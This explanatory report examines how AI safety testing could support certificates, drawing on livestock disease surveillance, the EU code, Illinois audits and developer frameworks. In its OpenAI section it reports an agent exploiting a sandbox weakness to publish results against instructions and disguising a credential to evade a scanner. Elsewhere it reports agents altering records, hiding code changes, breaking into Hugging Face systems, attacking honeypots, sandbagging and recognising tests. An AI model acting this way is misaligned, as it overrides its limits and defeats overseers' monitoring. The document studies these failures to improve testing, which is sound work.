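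A follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes tests for misbehaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces, where some AI agents altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for them. These failures show that a perfect score on the blackmail test reveals little about an agent's conduct in general. They don't show that the blackmail repair was narrow, since they are different behaviours.

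### What internal use revealed at OpenAI

Some failures appear only once people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests suited models that handle shorter tasks. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

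In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that should have kept it from publishing anything, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to keep a security scanner from recognising the credential.

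A short test would probably have missed the first failure. If such a model takes an hour on average to find a weakness, and is equally likely to find one in any minute, a ten-minute test would detect the problem about 15 percent of the time and a three-hour test 95 percent of the time.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But those incidents had also guided the design of the safeguards, so the replay gave little evidence of how well they would work on new ones.

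Evidence from use after the repair was also encouraging. By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed internal access, and it reported that better results on the new tests had led to safer behaviour in use. It did not say how many tasks the model had completed, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of circumvention. They also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the monitor.

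### Telling the explanations apart

A repair might appear to work in testing and fail elsewhere for at least three reasons. The training may have changed the model's behaviour only in situations like those it covered. The test may have left out the conditions in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. Or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Suppose a repaired model never misbehaves on the test set but does so in 6 percent of real tasks. Each comparison in the table changes one thing and keeps the rest as similar as possible.

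| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow repair | The repaired model on the old questions and on reworded ones | The behaviour returns, especially when the wording resembles the original bad data |
| Unrepresentative test | The unrepaired model on the old test and under working conditions | The old test misses much of the behaviour even before the repair |
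| Recognition of testing | The repaired model on the same task, with and without signs of a test | The behaviour becomes more common when the signs are gone |

The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the repairs were narrow. Small changes in wording brought the behaviour back, and innocent instructions triggered it in inoculated models but not in a model without the bad training. At OpenAI, an unrepresentative test is the better explanation. The model published its results during an internal evaluation and was open about why it disguised the credential, so it does not seem to have been behaving well for the testers. For covert actions, the experiments that edited the models' reasoning suggest that part of the explanation is that the models recognised they were being tested.

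Testers also need to allow for chance. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 151 runs in which AI agents had committed no detected safety violation. When the researchers gave the agents harmless extra skills and repeated the tasks, 50 of the runs contained a violation. Some of those 50 might have contained one even without the extra skills, because the researchers started from runs that happened to be clean. The overall results suggest that chance does not fully explain the violations, since the measure of unsafe actions on one benchmark rose for all five models, by 8.5 to 21 percentage points.

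The explanations can overlap. A developer who tunes a repair on one unrepresentative test will probably get a narrow repair, as happened with prompt injection. Recognition of the test is the hardest explanation to isolate, because removing the signs of a test can also change the task, and testers can't be sure they have found them all. Using real conversations or working environments helps, but the methods Donnelly and colleagues tried for reading a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to determine whether recognition is the explanation.

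The right response depends on which explanation is correct. A narrow repair needs more varied training, and an unrepresentative test needs replacing before anyone can judge the repair. If the model recognises the test, more training on the same prompts could make the problem worse by teaching it to distinguish them from real use more accurately.

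## Applying the older standards to AI certification

The European Union, Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic have rules for assessing the dangers of powerful AI models. Parts of these rules, such as outside inspections and a duty to report incidents, resemble the rules for exporting cattle. But none of them specifies a harm rate that testing must rule out, so they have no direct equivalent of the design prevalence in a livestock survey.

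### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

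For each of these risks, the developer has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users might get around. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar past assessments were, which gives developers a reason to track the accuracy of their own judgements.

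If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, then reduce the risk and assess it again. The code therefore presumes that a model is too dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. But the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, and can choose a lenient level at the start. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers have to set this level in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

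The code lists large enough samples and enough statistical power among the ways to show that a test is sound, but gives no figures for either. It also calls for evidence that test results reasonably predict how the model behaves outside the test, and for steps against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer that finds none has to count the lack of evaluators as extra uncertainty.

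The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to check its scoring. If the developer had scored 10 percent of the answers wrongly, five random examples would include none of the errors 59 percent of the time.

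### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers. It was the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

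The audits cover procedure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an earlier version than the one the governor signed, requires each large developer to write its own safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties.

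Livestock experts would call this an input-based standard. A clean audit is evidence that the company did what it said it would, but it does not show how likely its tests were to find a danger. A developer whose framework called for only 50 test prompts could in principle pass every year.

The law does protect the auditor's independence. The auditor and the audited party may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. On Santa Cruz, by contrast, the company that searched for surviving pigs had a contract that tied its payments to pig-free zones.

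Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so developers have less reason to avoid difficult tests.

### "Cannot rule out" and "falls short"

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that framework to EU and Californian law. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

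On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. While its assessment was still incomplete, the company tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run to gather "more evidence of alignment".

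OpenAI had confirmed the suspicion by 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

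On the same day, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reaches the opposite kind of conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1, but that the model falls short of CB-2, which means "functionally replacing rare expert talent".

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2 but describes the evidence as thin. The finding depends mainly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model unhelpful, up to 63 percent of comparable experts might have found it helpful.

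According to the review, one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, may also have given the model too little computing time. Anthropic allowed it a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two or three hours, at a well-paid scientist's rate. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its findings on chemical and biological weapons, although it had let outsiders review a similar version of the model for other risks.

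No finite number of tests can completely rule out a capability, so "cannot rule out" is always literally true. OpenAI used the phrase when early results were already worrying, then acted as if the capability was present. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it could not rule out a lower weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4 and released the model under stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System card*. So the two presumptions don't simply reflect different attitudes at the two companies.

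The difference comes partly from the hazards. A single working attack on a test computer can show that a model has a dangerous cyber capability. But nobody can responsibly test for CB-2 by letting a model help build a new biological weapon to see whether the weapon works. Testers have to rely on partial tasks and expert opinion, so they may never get a result as clear as Astra's. A company that waits for such a result before applying stricter safeguards could wait too long.

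Judging a new model by comparison with an earlier one can carry over uncertainty about the earlier model. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* said that finding Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 and judged its chemical and biological risk no greater than Mythos 5's. If the judgement about Mythos 5 was wrong, that comparison offers no reassurance about Opus 5. The EU code also lets developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

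### Counterparts in the older standards

The table pairs parts of the older standards with what an AI certificate could use instead.

| Older standard | Counterpart for AI | What a certificate would have to state |
|---|---|---|
| Design prevalence | A stated harm rate | The rate that the tests were large enough to rule out, and the scoring rule |
| Site | Evaluation set | Where the prompts came from and which uses they represent |
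| Reintroduction | A new version or new tools | Which changes require new tests |
| Waiting period | Limited, monitored release | How much use took place and how much harm the monitoring would have detected |
| Loss of disease-free status | Withdrawal of the certificate | How many harmful outputs, or what kind of incident, would end it |

The EU code is most developed on new versions and tools. A developer must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It must update its report after further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, or a near miss. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. A developer can test a new version before anyone uses it, whereas a country that has eliminated a disease usually cannot choose when the disease returns.

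For a monitored release, the amount of use matters more than the number of months. Suppose 1,000 testers each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and the monitoring detects half of all harmful actions. If it detects none in those 600,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is about 1 in 100,000 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

The first users may be a poor sample, however. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before expanding access. This limits the damage from misuse. But testers chosen because they seem trustworthy are the least likely to reveal how criminals would use the model, so their clean record is better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

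Withdrawing a certificate requires a different rule for common, minor harms than for catastrophic ones. One infected animal can end a country's disease-free status, but one harmful answer doesn't contradict a certificate that the harm rate is below 0.1 percent. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 percent, a random sample of 10,000 answers would contain 16 or more harmful ones just under 5 percent of the time. A regulator could therefore withdraw the certificate if such a sample contained at least 16 harmful answers. One confirmed case of help with a biological weapon would be enough for withdrawal.

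### Where the comparison fails

AI tests are cheap and easy to repeat. A tester can run thousands of copies of a model, change one condition at a time, and remove safeguards to see what they were preventing, whereas a vet cannot infect a healthy country to test how well surveillance detects a disease. The EU code asks developers to give some outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. For hazards that are not too rare, AI developers could therefore hold themselves to stricter sampling standards than livestock officials can.

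Models can also recognise tests, as the wary pigs on Santa Cruz may have recognised hunters. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought this had not yet distorted that model's test results much, but expected later models to get better at recognising tests.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show what a zero result can and cannot establish. In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber test. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did not try in any.

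Sol served as a positive control here. If Astra attacked as often as Sol, its chance of passing even ten independent tests would be about 1 in 3,700. But a model that attacked 5 percent of the time would have a 60 percent chance of passing all ten, and OpenAI did not give the number of tests in its announcement. Sol's result also cannot show whether Astra recognised the honeypots.

People also search for an AI system's failures, whereas bacteria contaminate wells regardless of which ones were sampled. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.74 percent of prompts. An attacker who tries 500 independent prompts has about a 98 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the attacker publishes a prompt that works reliably, thousands of others can copy it, and the harm rate in actual use rises even though the model has not changed. A certificate based on random prompts does not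 cover deliberate searching or copying.

### One certificate, worked through

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts and records no harmful output. The rule of three suggests an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the rate of harmful output. But the developer wrote 50 prompts from each of 60 templates, and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template. In a test on answers already known to be harmful, the developer's scoring model caught 80 percent.

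| Assumption added | Calculation | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts and perfect scoring | 3/3,000 | 0.10% |
| 60 templates of 50 prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 | 3 × (1 + 49 × 0.1)/3,000 | 0.59% |
| Scoring catches 80 percent of harmful answers | 0.59%/0.8 | 0.74% |

The developer can then write this sentence:

> With 95 percent confidence, version 2.1 of this model, used without tools, gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.74 percent of prompts drawn from the same source as our 60 templates. This bound assumes a correlation of 0.1 within templates and a scoring model that catches 80 percent of harmful answers.

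The sentence would be false if the developer had picked the 60 templates because the model did well on them. It does not cover version 2.2 or attackers who write other kinds of prompts. Even within its scope, it allows for up to 7,400 harmful answers in every million.

The assumed detection rate and correlation each need their own evidence. If the 80 percent detection rate came from 40 successes in 50 trials, the scoring model's true rate could be as low as 68 percent, which would raise the bound to 0.86 percent. The correlation matters more, because a value of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would raise the bound to about 2 percent. The developer would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the model that did sometimes fail.

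The design-effect calculation is also approximate, and probably conservative here. If the templates' harm rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.36 percent. If a few templates account for all the harm, it is about 0.64 percent.

A regulator who wanted a bound of 0.1 percent should ask for more templates. Adding prompts to the same 60 templates can never bring the approximate bound below 0.63 percent. With 50 prompts per template, the developer would need about 443 templates, or 22,150 prompts, to reach 0.1 percent. With one prompt per template, 3,750 prompts would be enough.

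### When testing may be enough

For some uses, a certificate like this could be all that a regulator needs. Suppose a city uses a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits, and officials will tolerate one wrong answer in 100. They can draw 299 real questions at random, keep them secret from the developer, and check the answers by hand. If every answer is right, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, without having to understand how the model works or trust the developer.

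Kaur argued that testing becomes a poor way to tell one harm rate from half that rate once the rate falls below about 1 in 70,000. Whether that limit is good enough depends on the harm and the amount of use. At that rate, a service that gives ten million answers a day would produce about 143 harmful ones. That may be acceptable if the harmful answers are only rude, but it is far too many if each gives someone a working recipe for a nerve agent.

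### Claims that have to survive severe tests

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture and try hard to refute it, an idea that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A severe test is one that would probably expose a false claim, so a severe test of safety has a high detection probability. Navaie also wants the evidence to be stronger the more serious and irreversible a failure would be.

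A rule based on severity has a clear advantage over counting prompts. Three thousand polite requests for a bomb recipe may be a weaker test than one skilled attacker working for a week, yet a developer who reports only the number of prompts gets more credit for the polite requests. The rule would also reward researchers for finding failures, which Navaie considers more informative than a high average score.

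He goes further and argues that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. That reason is not sufficient by itself, because the rule of three already assumes an unlimited number of possible samples, and 3,000 random ones still give a valid bound on the failure rate. The difficulty is that nobody can draw a random sample of the prompts that future attackers will write.

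Navaie also warns that a pass may be evidence that a model is deceptive. This is partly right, because a pass can make deception more likely even as it makes the model less likely to be unsafe overall. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a 40 percent chance of being openly unsafe, and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe but able to hide it during tests. Safe and deceptive models always pass the test, and openly unsafe ones pass 10 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance of deception rises from 10 to about 16 percent, but the total chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50 to about 22 percent.

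Navaie coded ten alignment papers for a pilot study and found no independent check of the central claim in any of them. This is also a zero result, and the upper end of his interval for the true share of papers with such a check is 28 percent. He is collecting a larger sample.

Navaie does not say when testing can stop. He uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours only as an analogy, and his proposed code would make research easier to audit but would not certify that any system is safe. A regulator who must decide by a set date whether a model can be sold would still need another rule.

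### Combining evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use them too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe the debate about how to do this as still at an early stage.

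*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. In the worked certificate, the claim is that the model rarely gives harmful answers to the public. The 3,000 prompts are one piece of evidence, and the argument must include reasons to think they resemble what the public will ask. Lee and colleagues list other kinds of evidence that could support the same claim, including studies of a model's internal workings, expert judgement, formal proofs, and records of actual use.

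A safety case can address hazards that are too rare to measure by testing alone. A developer might argue that a model lacks the knowledge to design a weapon, that filters would block most attempts to get that knowledge, and that monitoring would catch the rest. The whole argument can be strong even if each part is only moderately reliable. Critics can also challenge a single step, which is difficult when a company says only that it judges the risk to be low.

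However, the parts have to fail independently, as the sources of evidence do in a livestock survey. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to defeat its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, so 8.5 percent got past the model. Suppose a second safeguard stops 90 percent of those and works equally well on all of them. Then 0.85 percent of the original prompts get through both. If instead a fifth of the prompts that defeat the model always defeat the second safeguard too, and it stops 90 percent of the rest, 2.4 percent get through, nearly three times as many.

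A safety case starts from its claim and then gathers support for it, which can also make weak evidence look better than it is. Developers write the case for their own product, and they can fill a gap in the evidence by comparing the product with an existing system. Lee and colleagues note that people often judge an AI system by whether it is no worse than an existing one, even if the existing one was never certified. An independent reviewer should therefore ask how likely each piece of evidence was to come out differently if the claim were false.

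Safety cases for AI also go out of date faster than those for aircraft or reactors. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and an organisation that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes. A hospital could have a sound safety case for its appointment assistant, and the supplier could replace the underlying model the next day. To keep the case valid, the hospital would need a contract that requires the supplier to announce each change early enough for the hospital to repeat the affected tests.
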